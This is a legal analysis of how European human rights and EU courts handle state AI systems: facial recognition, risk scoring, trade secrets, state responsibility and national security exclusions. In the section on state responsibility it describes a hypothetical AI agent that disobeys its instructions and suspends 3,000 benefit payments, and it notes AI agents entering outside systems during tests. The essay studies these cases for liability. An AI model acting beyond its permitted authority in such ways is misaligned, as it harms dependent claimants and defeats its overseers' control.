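The police were already planning to put cameras on street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). More than 470,000 people had passed the cameras during the Croydon pilot, which led to 173 arrests. In November, Privacy International (2026) reported that 100 officers would carry facial recognition on their mobile devices for six months. This raises the "where" question again, because officers could identify anyone they meet, wherever they go.

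### Why Luxembourg excluded self-learning systems

The Luxembourg Court has set standards for algorithms themselves as well as for the officials who use them. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it also ruled on the algorithms France uses to look for signs of terrorism in communications data. The judges treated this as a search of everyone's records, even though officials see only the matches. They allowed it on the same terms as general data retention, so only during a serious threat to national security, and added these conditions:

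- The criteria must be specific and reliable enough to point to people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect of terrorism.
- The criteria must not treat a person's race, religion or political opinions as a sign of terrorism in themselves.
- A human being must examine each match before the authorities act against anyone.
- The authorities must regularly check that the criteria and the databases are reliable and up to date.

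The requirement of reliability fills a gap in the Strasbourg Court's interception criteria.

Two years later the Luxembourg Court went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case brought by the Belgian group of that name. It concerned a 2016 EU directive that makes airlines send passengers' booking data to national authorities, whose computers compare the data with police databases and with criteria that may reveal unknown suspects. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It noted that human reviewers had found at least five out of six automated matches in 2018 and 2019 to be false.

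The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The judges held that this rules out self-learning AI that can change its criteria, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. They added that if nobody can understand why a program picked out a traveller, an official cannot properly review the match, and the traveller cannot effectively challenge it in court as discriminatory.

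It is unclear how much AI this ruling excludes. According to NEC's evidence in *Bridges*, its software learns only in the company's laboratories, which release a new version about once a year. Such software does not change its own criteria while the police are using it, so the ruling would not exclude it on a literal reading, which a government will prefer. But it may be just as hard to explain why the software produced a particular match, and the judges' concern about court challenges would apply in full.

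### Germany: judging the statute by what it allows

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws that let the police in Hesse and Hamburg link and analyse their databases automatically. The Hesse police did this thousands of times a year with hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. The Hamburg police had not yet used their power.

The judges could rule without inspecting hessenDATA because they measured the interference by everything the two laws permitted, including the kinds of data and the methods of analysis. Neither law set tight enough limits, so the police could have built profiles of people who appeared in old files only as witnesses or victims. The Court held that such far-reaching analysis requires a sufficiently specific danger to an important interest, such as someone's life or liberty. It struck down the Hamburg provision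 and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

The Court cited the Luxembourg passenger ruling and warned that self-learning systems may change so much from their original programming that the state loses control of them. It required special procedural safeguards for their use but did not ban them. It was also concerned that someone could manipulate a private company's software, or use it to access police data, without the police noticing.

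A court that judges a law by the most intrusive system it permits doesn't need to inspect a secret system, because anyone can read the statute. The Hague court did something similar when it counted the possible use of deep learning against SyRI. Governments may object that they could lose a case over a system they never meant to use, but they can prevent this by excluding that system in the law. The English judges were much less willing to look ahead, and declined to consider the Croydon cameras.

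### Explanations and trade secrets

A woman in Austria, known in the case as CK, could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. She asked the company that ran the check, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had assessed her. The company disclosed very little, citing trade secrets, and what it did disclose suggested that her credit was good.

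In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles a person subject to an automated decision to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, because the person could not understand it. Telling them how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

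A supplier can provide that last kind of explanation even for a system that nobody fully understands, by changing one input and running the program again. The teacher might learn that her risk score would have been low if she had attended two demonstrations instead of five. She would still not know whether attending demonstrations has anything to do with violence, but she could challenge the score on that point.

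The Court also ruled that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company in *Bridges* never had to give its training data to anyone. A rule like this would have let a judge see the data without revealing them to the company's competitors.

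The passenger ruling contains a similar rule for public authorities. If a traveller challenges a decision in court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The traveller must be able to do the same, unless this would threaten state security.

*Dun & Bradstreet* does not directly cover police software, because police work falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, and the directive gives people weaker rights of access. The Strasbourg Court could still use the ruling to interpret Article 8, much as the Dutch judges used the GDPR's principles.

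### Yalçınkaya: evidence the defence could not test

The Strasbourg Court expects national judges to let the defence test digital evidence used to imprison someone. A Turkish court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, who worked as a teacher, to more than six years in prison for belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was data indicating that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The Turkish intelligence service had obtained the app's server data. Yalçınkaya denied using the app and asked for the raw data and an independent examination.

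The Turkish courts convicted Yalçınkaya without giving him the raw electronic data used as evidence against him or explaining why he could not have it. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Grand Chamber held by 16 votes to 1 that this violated his right to a fair trial under Article 6. It accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold raw data, but said national judges then had to make up for the disadvantage to the defence, for example by ordering an independent check of the data. The Court noted that complex technology can make it harder for judges to establish whether electronic evidence is authentic and accurate.

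There was good reason to test this evidence, because Turkish prosecutors had acknowledged in December 2017 that other apps had sent 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their owners' knowledge.

The same reasoning would apply to a facial recognition match that a prosecutor used as proof, although ByLock was not an AI system. The reasoning is less useful to someone the police never charge. The teacher, whom officers turn away from protests, could not invoke the rights of a criminal defendant and would have to look for equivalent safeguards in Article 8. A successful application also does not guarantee a different result, as a Turkish court convicted Yalçınkaya again at a retrial in 2024.

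### Which methods worked

Reversing the burden of proof has worked best so far. It allowed people with no evidence of a fault to win *Bridges* and the SyRI case, and the judges did not need to understand the software, only to ask what the authority had done to check it. But an authority can then produce a favourable study, and a court in judicial review may accept it unread if the other side does not challenge it. Challenging it means paying an expert to read the study, and the expert has to address a question the judges consider relevant, which Utley did not do.

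Banning a technique is the only one of these methods that deals directly with outputs nobody can explain. A judge needs to know what type of system the authority uses, but not how it reached a particular result. But the Luxembourg exclusion depends partly on one word in a directive, and a supplier may be able to avoid it by freezing its model between updates. The exclusion would also be a crude rule for facial recognition, because a laboratory can measure a system's errors even if no engineer can explain them.

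Disclosure to a judge is hard to replace when a system makes a mistake about an individual. An acceptable average error rate did not help Thompson, who was cleared by information about two particular people. But a judge who receives technical material will usually need an independent expert, and a court cannot order disclosure of reasons that do not exist.

The Strasbourg Court already has the powers it needs for the first and last of these methods. Article 38 of the Convention obliges states to help it examine a case, and the Court's rules let it draw inferences when a government withholds information. If the government refused to provide any tests of the teacher's risk score, the judges could find its safeguards inadequate without seeing the program. If it did provide a test, the teacher would need to know how often the software had wrongly labelled peaceful demonstrators as violent, because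 an overall accuracy figure could hide the error she was complaining about.

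## Who answers when a state's AI system does what nobody ordered

In the surveillance cases, the Strasbourg Court judged powers that states had chosen to use. A parliament had passed the law and an official had signed the warrant, so the judges could ask whether the law was clear and the official independent. A *misbehaving system* makes errors or takes actions that its operator neither ordered nor intended, so the judges have no such choice to examine. For example, nobody in the Metropolitan Police decided to stop Thompson instead of his brother. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely by themselves) entered real outside systems during their developers' tests.

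The surveillance safeguards are still of some use, because a log shows what a system did and a supervisor may be able to stop it. But even with clear rules, full records and an independent supervisor, a government's software could still cut off someone's income.

An early draft of the Framework Convention would have given judges a decision to review. According to Stoyanova's article on the Council of Europe treaty, the June 2022 draft assumed that any public use of AI interferes with human rights. Before deploying a system, authorities would have needed a legal basis and would have had to consider whether the deployment was necessary and proportionate. The negotiators weakened this rule in the next draft and had deleted it by July 2023.

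When nobody ordered what a state's AI system did, an applicant can still argue that it counts as the state's own act. Lawyers call this *attribution*. Alternatively, she can argue that the state breached a positive obligation by failing to prevent the harm. Attribution is usually better for her because she may not have to show that anyone could have foreseen what happened.

### Officials who disobey

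In the autumn of 1971, police officers repeatedly assaulted detainees at Palace Barracks, near Belfast. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (1978) found that this was inhuman treatment contrary to Article 3. It held that a state's higher authorities are "strictly liable for the conduct of their subordinates" and "cannot shelter behind their inability" to control them.

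General international law has a similar rule. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on state responsibility, published in its *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001). Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

Spain argued in 1898 that without such a rule, a victim could seldom prove whether an official had acted on orders. An AI agent raises the same problem of proof, since the agency that runs it may hold the only record of its instructions.

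### Is the software an official or a tool?

These rules are about people, and scholars disagree about how they apply to software that acts by itself. The debate is mostly about weapons. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that only human conduct can make a state responsible, and that this conduct must have helped to cause the violation. She distinguishes four situations, which have rough equivalents in a benefits office:

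| How the system works | Human conduct that makes the state responsible | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| An operator is genuinely in control | The operator's | A caseworker uses software to read a handwritten form |
| The system acts alone once someone activates it | The decision to deploy it and the limits set for it | An agent suspends payments when documents are missing |
| An operator approves recommendations but has little chance to assess them | The operator's, or the decision to adopt the system | A caseworker approves hundreds of risk scores a day |
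| A future system evolves beyond human control | The link may be too weak | None at present |

For the last situation, Boutin suggests that the law could treat the system itself as an agent acting under the state's direction or control. But she is uneasy about treating a machine as an independent agent.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, rejects the requirement of causation. In her view, even a highly autonomous weapon is a tool of the person who uses it. If that person is performing a function of the state, the result is the state's act, even if the weapon strikes a target nobody intended. She relies on Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules on attribution. He wrote that attribution had nothing to do with natural causality. She also finds Boutin inconsistent, because if the decision to deploy a system is enough in the second situation, it should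 be enough in the fourth.

In Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Rohit Gupta agrees with Gaeta about causation but not about fully autonomous systems. He argues that Article 7 covers a commander who exceeds orders but not a machine that does so. For such machines, he would rely on the state's duty to protect people from harm. Magdalena Pacholska's *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) proposes treating weapons that can rewrite their own rules as agents of the state, much like its organs. Gupta replies that this would be new law, and he says Pacholska accepts that.

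Gaeta has the better argument for the software that public authorities use now. If a state were responsible for a system only while its officials controlled the result, it could reduce its responsibility by supervising the system less. The disagreement matters less in a benefits office than on a battlefield, because Boutin would also hold the state responsible when an agency deploys an AI agent and sets its limits. However, no human rights court is known to have decided whether a state is responsible for software that departs from its instructions.

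### Contractors and suppliers

An agency's use of software is the state's conduct, even if the agency bought the software from a company. It is less clear whether the conduct is the state's when the company runs the system and deals with claimants itself.

Under the International Law Commission's Article 5, a state is responsible for the conduct of a company that its law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that supplies prison guards. This applies even if the company has considerable discretion and, under Article 7, even if the guards exceed their powers. Article 8 covers private parties who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Financial dependence on the state is not enough. The International Court of Justice refused in 1986 to attribute all the acts of the Nicaraguan contras to the United States, even though the US had financed them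 heavily.

A company may process benefit claims for an agency under an ordinary contract. If its AI agent breaks the agency's instructions, Article 5 may not apply, because no statute gives the company public powers. Article 8 is also doubtful, because the AI agent did not follow instructions. Gaeta points out that Article 7, which contains the rule on disobedience, does not extend to private parties who come under Article 8, so it would not make the state responsible either.

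The Framework Convention deals with this situation better. It covers private actors who work on behalf of public authorities, including, according to the Explanatory Report, companies under contract. A judge could use this to decide when a state remains responsible for a service it has outsourced.

The Strasbourg Court ruled on delegation in *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014). In 1973 a teacher sexually abused Louise O'Keeffe at an Irish primary school that the state funded but the Catholic Church managed. The Grand Chamber held that a state cannot escape its duty to protect pupils by delegating it to private bodies. Ireland had failed to set up an effective system for detecting and reporting abuse, so the judges did not need to treat the teacher's crimes as acts of the state.

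A state may also have duties before it deploys a system. Boutin argues that the state must seek information from suppliers and test what it buys, and that wilful blindness is no excuse. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal took a similar view of supplier secrecy, though under British equality law. The European Court of Human Rights' background paper on AI mentions a 2020 recommendation in which the Committee of Ministers asked governments to review how they procure algorithmic systems.

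### Osman and Öneryıldız

If the judges do not attribute the system's act to the state, the applicant has to rely on a positive obligation, and what the authorities knew then matters. The usual starting point is *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 shot and wounded him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had received enough warnings to prevent the attack.

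The Court held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate threat to an identified person's life from a third party's crimes and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers to avoid it. The duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. The family lost on this point because the police could not have known at any decisive stage that the danger was real and immediate.

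This test suits few AI failures, because it is about threats to life and an agency usually cannot tell in advance whom its software will harm. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is more useful. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the waste buried nearby slum houses. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of Maşallah Öneryıldız's relatives. An expert report had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier.

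The Grand Chamber held that states must regulate dangerous activities with rules suited to each activity, covering its licensing, operation, safety and supervision. States must also inform the public and have procedures for identifying technical faults and human errors. The applicant did not have to show that the authorities knew his family in particular was in danger. The Court also found a violation of his right to property over the loss of his house.

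A court could easily extend this reasoning to software that controls drug doses or sends out ambulances. It would be harder to call a benefits system a dangerous activity. But in *O'Keeffe*, the judges accepted that general knowledge of a risk can be enough when people depend on a public service. Irish authorities had not known about the teacher in that case, but they knew from prosecutions that adults sexually abused children.

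A state is not necessarily responsible for harm just because the risk was foreseeable. In an article on the Council of Europe treaty, Stoyanova explains that a state that could have prevented harm may not have been obliged to, because the necessary measures would have been unreasonable or would have damaged other important interests. Gupta, writing on Verfassungsblog, expects states to argue that they did their best and that nobody could have predicted what an opaque system would do.

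### What an assessment would have revealed

The phrase "ought to have known" implies a standard of care, which AI instruments can help to supply. Article 16 of the Framework Convention requires risk assessments to consider the severity and probability of possible effects. It also requires, where appropriate, new tests after any significant modification. Under Article 12, measures to promote reliability may include technical standards and information on whether the people responsible for a system have followed them.

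The committee that drafted the treaty also produced HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It adopted the method on 28 November 2024, and the European Court of Human Rights' background paper describes it as non-binding. The method has four parts:

1. analyse the system's purpose, its design and the setting in which people will use it;
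2. consult the people it may affect;
3. assess the possible harm by its scale, its scope, how far it can be reversed and how probable it is;
4. plan how to reduce the harm and provide remedies.

The assessors then repeat the work as the system or its setting changes.

Judges could use these steps as evidence of what a competent authority would have found out, much as they used climate commitments in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. If an ordinary assessment would have revealed that an AI agent could suspend payments, the agency ought to have known this even if it never did the assessment.

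An assessment can also count against the state that made it. If it identified a risk and officials did nothing, it would be evidence that they knew of the risk, as the methane report was in *Öneryıldız*. Some officials may therefore prefer not to write their concerns down. A court can discourage this by treating a missing assessment as a failure in itself, as the Court of Appeal effectively did in *Bridges*.

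It is less clear how precise a warning has to be. Every public authority knows that AI systems make mistakes. If that knowledge were enough, "ought to have known" would cover almost any failure, and the state would be strictly liable in practice. But applicants would almost never win if they had to show that officials could have predicted the exact error. A reasonable middle course would be to ask whether the authority could have foreseen that kind of failure, but no judgment has settled the question for AI.

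### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by risk of error. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications but could not see why they had scored so high. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

Parents who had forgotten a signature or had not paid their full share of the childcare costs often had to repay the entire benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. Families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

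Several national bodies uncovered what had happened:

- **The National Ombudsman** reported in 2017 on the harsh treatment of more than 200 families who had used the same childminding agency.
- **Journalists and members of parliament**, helped by a lawyer for some of the parents, obtained documents and kept asking questions.
- **The data protection authority** found in 2020 that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It later imposed a fine of €2.75 million.
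- **A parliamentary committee** concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It criticised the government, parliament and the administrative courts.

The government resigned in January 2021. It had already promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and a new government organisation handled tens of thousands of claims. The Strasbourg Court had no part in exposing or remedying the scandal.

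The parents would have had good arguments there. In *Gaygusuz v. Austria* (1996), the Court held that a state needs very weighty reasons to treat people differently in social security solely because of their nationality. But the scandal is only partly an example of a system doing what nobody ordered, because officials chose to include citizenship in the model and others applied the repayment rule.

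It also shows how hard it can be to trace harm to software. Fraud investigators, not the model, had singled out the childminding agency discussed in the Ombudsman's report. A parent with a high score might have passed the check easily, and the model might never have flagged a parent who faced a ruinous demand.

### An agent that stops payments

Suppose a national benefits agency buys an AI agent to check housing benefit claims. The agency instructs it to collect documents and make recommendations, and forbids it to stop any payment without an official's approval. But the account the agency gives it for updating claimants' records can also suspend payments. One Friday night, the agent suspends 3,000 payments because documents are missing.

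One of the claimants is a cleaner with two children. She misses two months' rent, and her landlord begins eviction proceedings. The agency restores her payments after seven weeks and blames the supplier.

She could rely on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1, which protects property, including benefits to which someone has a legal right. Every Council of Europe state except Switzerland and Monaco has ratified the protocol.

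*Attribution* should not be difficult. The agency is part of the state, and the agent was doing the agency's work through the agency's account. If a caseworker had suspended the payments against orders, the state would clearly be responsible under existing law. No judgment applies that rule to software, but Gaeta would treat the agent as the agency's tool, and Boutin would point to the decision to deploy it with that account.

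The agency's instructions would then weaken its defence. A state can interfere with property only under conditions provided for by law, and the agency would be arguing that nobody had authorised the suspension. The cleaner could therefore win without showing that anyone had foreseen the suspension.

The Court also tends to object when states pass the cost of their own mistakes on to individuals. In *Čakarević v. Croatia* (2018), the authorities kept paying a woman unemployment benefit for nearly three years after her entitlement ended, then demanded the money back. The Court found that the demand violated her right to property.

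Foreseeability would matter if the judges refused to attribute the agent's act to the state. The cleaner would argue that any competent assessment would have examined what the agent's account could do, and that a test with invented claims might have revealed the problem. If the supplier had changed the underlying model a week earlier, she could cite the treaty's rule on testing after significant modifications. It is uncertain whether the agency would be at fault for missing a change the supplier had not told it about.

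The agency might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to meet its obligations. Under the International Law Commission's Article 23, this defence fails if the state's conduct contributed to the situation or the state had assumed the risk. An agency that gave an AI agent the power to suspend payments would probably fail on both grounds.

*Causation* is partly settled. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, where the harm would not have happened otherwise, from legal causation, where the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The agency's log would show that the agent stopped the payments, so the cleaner would not need to know why it did. The eviction is more remote, because it also depended on her landlord and her savings.

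In *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), about children whom social services had failed to protect from abuse, the Strasbourg Court held that a state can be responsible for failing to take reasonable measures that had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. This test for positive obligations does not require proof that the measures would have prevented the harm. An alert after the first hundred suspensions would easily meet it. The law is much less helpful if the agent only moved her file down a queue, since she might never discover that this had happened.

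The national authorities would have to provide a remedy first. If they admitted the violation and paid her arrears and the costs of the eviction case, the European Court of Human Rights would normally no longer consider her a victim. Paying only the arrears would probably not be enough. The supplier could not be a defendant in that court, but the agency could sue it under their contract.

A judgment in her favour would not directly compensate the other 2,999 claimants. The state would have to take general measures, which might include removing the agent's power to suspend payments. But if the supplier cannot explain why the agent ignored its instructions, existing human rights law does not settle whether the agency may keep using the agent for other work. Even the Framework Convention would only require the state to assess whether such systems need a moratorium or a ban.

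## Whether national security puts AI systems beyond the courts' reach

Suppose the police give the security service the software that scored the teacher. The program, the data and the score stay the same, and Article 8 still applies. But she loses most of the help she had from the AI Act and the Framework Convention, because both contain exclusions for national security.

### What the exclusions say

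| Instrument | What it excludes | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, Article 3 | A party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests; national defence is outside the treaty altogether | For security activities, international law, including human rights obligations, and respect for democratic institutions |
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | The Act's rules, if someone also uses the system for another purpose, such as ordinary policing |
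| Convention 108+, Article 11(3) | For security and defence, a party may limit its regulator's powers, by law and only as far as necessary and proportionate | Most of the treaty, and a duty to provide independent and effective review |

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the first of these a blanket exemption. It points out that, under the Explanatory Report, the exemption applies to any type of entity, so a company that runs a system for an intelligence service is also outside the treaty. "Blanket" fairly describes the clause's coverage, but the European Commission (2025) stresses that excluded security activities must still comply with international human rights law. The treaty does not explain what that law requires of an AI system, so a judge who follows the clause has to rely on Article 8 again.

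The Framework Convention covers ordinary police work unless national security interests are at stake. A government will be tempted to define those interests too broadly, particularly to include political protest. The Luxembourg Court has not always accepted national security claims under data protection law. In January 2024 it held that the GDPR applied to a parliamentary committee investigating a state-protection authority, because the committee's work was not itself a national security activity.

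The European Convention has no comparable exclusion. Article 8 lists national security as an aim that can justify an interference, but the government must still show that its law is adequate and the interference necessary. Articles 10 and 11, on expression and assembly, work the same way. Article 9, on religion and belief, does not list national security among its permitted aims, and the ban on torture in Article 3 allows no exceptions.

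A state can go further only if it *derogates* under Article 15, which lets it temporarily suspend some of its obligations during a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It must inform the Council of Europe's Secretary General, and its measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires. Ukraine derogated from Article 8, among others, after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The Strasbourg Court reviews derogations too. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), it accepted that Britain faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but not that this justified detaining foreign terrorist suspects without trial when British suspects could not be detained in the same way.

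### Nothing to import, or an exclusion to import

Intelligence services run some of the least visible state AI systems, and the new instruments cover these systems least. A judge deciding how a police force should test a risk score will find several relevant texts. If the score belongs to an intelligence service, the same texts may contain only a clause excluding it, and the government will ask the judge to apply that exclusion when interpreting the older right. Under *Demir and Baykara*, a court can take outside texts into account when they show common ground in a precise area. The government would argue that the common ground here is an agreement to exempt security services.

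This argument is weak for the AI Act. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state, so the exclusion reflects the limits of the EU's powers rather than a view about what privacy requires. The states that negotiated the Framework Convention had no such limit, so their exclusion is better evidence of what they wanted, but they also wrote into the exclusion that human rights obligations continue to apply. The negotiating record is unlikely to settle the point because, as Stoyanova notes in an article on the Convention, the public documents from the plenary sessions do not show individual states' positions, and the drafting group met in confidence.

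The exclusion for defence is easier to answer. According to the European Commission, it follows from the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit, but this limit has never stopped the Strasbourg Court from judging armed forces. In *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the Court found that Britain had failed to properly investigate the deaths of Iraqi civilians during the occupation of Basra.

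Exclusions can spread into national law, though. Bulgaria's data protection act once covered national security unless a special statute provided otherwise. In 2019 parliament reversed this rule, and the government explained that the new EU data protection laws did not cover national security either. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found, in research cited by the European Court of Human Rights, that data protection authorities in Belgium, Croatia, Greece and Lithuania also lost their supervision of national security matters in the reforms that followed the EU laws. Authorities in Cyprus and Sweden gained powers, so EU law did not require states to remove this supervision.

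### Analogy, surveillance case law or deference

Although the AI Act excludes national security, a court can still use one of its standards by analogy. The court looks at how the Act deals with a problem that the security service also has, such as an official who trusts a score he cannot check, without applying the Act to the service. The risk is that lawmakers had a good reason to leave intelligence work out. For instance, a public register of AI systems could show a hostile state what to avoid.

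The Strasbourg Court can also rely on its own surveillance judgments. It wrote these with intelligence services in mind, and they contain no exclusion for national security, but they do not cover accuracy.

A court can also defer to the state, which knows more about the threats it faces. The European Court of Human Rights came close to this in *Leander v. Sweden* (1987). Torsten Leander lost a job at a naval museum because of a secret file he was not allowed to see, and the Court gave Sweden wide latitude and accepted its safeguards. Official inquiries later found that none of the controls had worked properly. A Venice Commission report, which the Court quotes in *Kanev*, explains that the people in charge of each control had assumed the others were working. The same could easily happen with AI if the supervisor assumes that the supplier tested the software and the supplier assumes that the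 security service did.

In *Kanev* the Court relied on its own case law and on analogy, mainly with the Law Enforcement Directive. When the judges summarised EU law, they mentioned that the directive does not cover national security, but they did not explain why this was no obstacle to the analogy.

The analogy was easier to draw there than it would be for AI, because data protection law already has rules for people who cannot see their files for security reasons. Neither the AI Act nor the Framework Convention has similar rules for intelligence services. A judge could borrow their general duties on testing and documentation, but would have to work out how an intelligence service should comply with them.

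### Security officers inside private organisations

Ten weeks before *Kanev*, the same seven judges had decided another case about Bulgaria's State Agency for National Security, but on the basis of the surveillance judgments. *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (17 February 2026) concerned "agents on cover", who are the Agency's own officers rather than informants. They take a position in an organisation and conceal only that they work for the Agency.

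Until 2018 the Agency needed an organisation's agreement to place officers in it. New regulations removed that condition and let officers enter private organisations or work in the liberal professions, which include journalism and accountancy. The Agency agreed to exempt lawyers in private practice after the bar objected. Green Alliance, an environmental association, challenged the regulations and lost. The Supreme Administrative Court reasoned that these officers could not use surveillance equipment, so they did not need a judge's approval, and that their work could not affect anyone's private life, home or correspondence.

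The Strasbourg judges unanimously disagreed. As Vassileva explains, they held that an officer inside the association could read its correspondence and would have long-term access to its offices, which count as its "home" under Article 8. They applied the two-part test from *Zakharov*, so the association did not have to show that an officer had ever joined it. The Court found a "level of unreality" in the government's suggestion that the people affected could sue the officers, because those people had no lawful way of learning about the deployment.

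The regulations lacked almost every safeguard the Court looked for. Practically any organisation could be a target, deployments had no time limit, and nobody outside the Agency had to approve them. There were no rules on storing the information officers collected. The judgment became final on 17 May 2026.

The judges looked at what the officers could find out, not at how Bulgarian law classified them. A security service that describes its AI as merely analysing information it already holds should expect the same approach. But the Court used *Ekimdzhiev*, the earlier judgment on Bulgarian wiretapping, as its benchmark, and Vassileva wonders whether the flaws would have been so visible without it. There is no such benchmark for an intelligence service's AI.

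Judges Pavli and Ní Raifeartaigh voted with their colleagues in *Green Alliance* and dissented in *Kanev*. In *Kanev* they objected mainly to how Kanev had worded his request, so the two votes are only partly comparable. Still, an applicant who wants to persuade every judge in a national security case would do well to start with the surveillance judgments.

### How Luxembourg reached the intelligence agencies' data

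The Luxembourg Court must respect the national security exclusions in EU law, but it has read at least one of them narrowly. In 2015 the British government acknowledged that its intelligence agencies had been obtaining communications data in bulk from telecoms companies under a 1984 Act. The campaign group Privacy International challenged this in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies. The tribunal asked the Luxembourg Court whether EU law applied, since the EU's directive on electronic privacy excludes state security.

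In *Privacy International* (October 2020), decided on the same day as *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU Court of Justice held that the ePrivacy Directive applied to British rules that made companies hand over their customers' data. The directive regulates what companies do with that data, and a national security purpose does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. The Court then ruled that a state may not make companies give its agencies traffic and location data in a general and indiscriminate way. If a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies, the directive does not apply, and people have to rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

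For AI, this ruling is more useful for challenging the supply of data to a system than for challenging the system itself. The AI Act excludes national security uses "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it probably does not cover a model just because a company runs it for the security service. But if the state requires a phone company to supply the model with customers' records, EU law still applies to that requirement.

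In *La Quadrature*, the same reasoning allowed the Luxembourg Court to set its conditions for France's counter-terrorism algorithms. These conditions may be the best material available to a Strasbourg judge because the Court wrote them for a national security system, so a government could not object that they were never meant for one.

### Classified documents under Rule 44F

A court that applies a standard to a secret system also needs evidence about it. The Strasbourg Court adopted Rule 44F, on highly sensitive documents, in September 2023. The aim was to ease the concerns that stop governments and applicants from submitting such material, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *European Court introduces new rules on highly sensitive documents* (2023). The procedure in the European Court of Human Rights' Rules of Court has five steps:

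1. A government asks the Court not to disclose a document to the applicant or the public, because this would harm national security. It does not have to hand the document over at this point. Applicants can make similar requests for equally compelling reasons.
2. A committee of three judges who are not deciding the case considers the request.
3. The parties and the judges look for a compromise, such as a summary, a redacted version or a closed hearing.
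4. If they cannot find one, the government must give specific reasons, unless the reasons are themselves too sensitive.
5. If the Chamber considers the document essential, it may take it into account in a form the government has agreed to, bearing in mind that the applicant could not comment. Otherwise it may draw inferences.

Bulgaria made such a request in *Kanev* for a classified document it had produced. A special committee from another section of the Court ruled on the request, but the published judgment does not give the outcome or describe the document. This probably mattered little, because the Court was judging Bulgaria's safeguards and wrote that it did not know what data, if any, the Agency had collected about the applicants.

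Human rights groups had opposed the rule in draft. In the *Joint NGO Response to the Standing Committee on the Rules of Court* (2022), Amnesty International and four other organisations urged the Court never to rely on evidence that the applicant had not seen. They argued that an applicant most needs to see a document when it is essential to the case, and they feared that national courts would copy the practice. The Court's own case law partly supports them. In *A. and Others*, the Court held that British judges could not uphold a person's detention mainly on secret evidence if he had no real chance to answer it.

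With a classified AI system, the judges would also need help understanding the evidence. Rule 44F does not specifically provide for a technical expert or a security-cleared lawyer to test the government's account. The Court can consult experts under its general powers, and the rule allows "other protective measures", so the judges could try to agree on an expert whom the government trusts to examine the system.

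A summary would often be enough. For example, the security service could tell the teacher how many peaceful people its software had wrongly rated as violent in tests, without revealing which factors the software uses.

### The case that would settle it

No court has decided whether the AI exclusions also apply under Article 8, and most cases about secret AI will not require the Court to do so. If a system has no clear legal basis or no independent supervisor, the state will lose under the surveillance judgments, as Bulgaria did in *Green Alliance*.

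A decisive case would have to come from a state with good general safeguards, including a clear statute and a supervisor who can see everything and give binding orders. The system would have to serve national security alone, so that the exclusions clearly covered it. The complaint would have to depend on something found in the AI instruments but not in the surveillance judgments, such as a test of accuracy before first use. Ideally, the Framework Convention would be in force and the state would have ratified it. The government could not then object that it had never accepted the treaty, and would have to rely on its Article 3.

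Something close to this could come from France, where specialised judges can examine secret files. Someone would have to challenge the country's intelligence algorithms there, lose, and then apply to the Strasbourg court. France has not joined the Framework Convention in its own name, so the case would test the AI Act's exclusion more directly than the treaty's.

Even then, the judges could avoid the question. *Kanev* sets five requirements, one of which is that the supervising authority must be able to consider properly whether the data processing complies with the European Convention. An authority can hardly do that if it doesn't know how often a risk score is wrong. The Court could therefore take the cautious course of requiring an accuracy test as part of effective supervision, without citing any AI instrument. The security service would still have to test its software.
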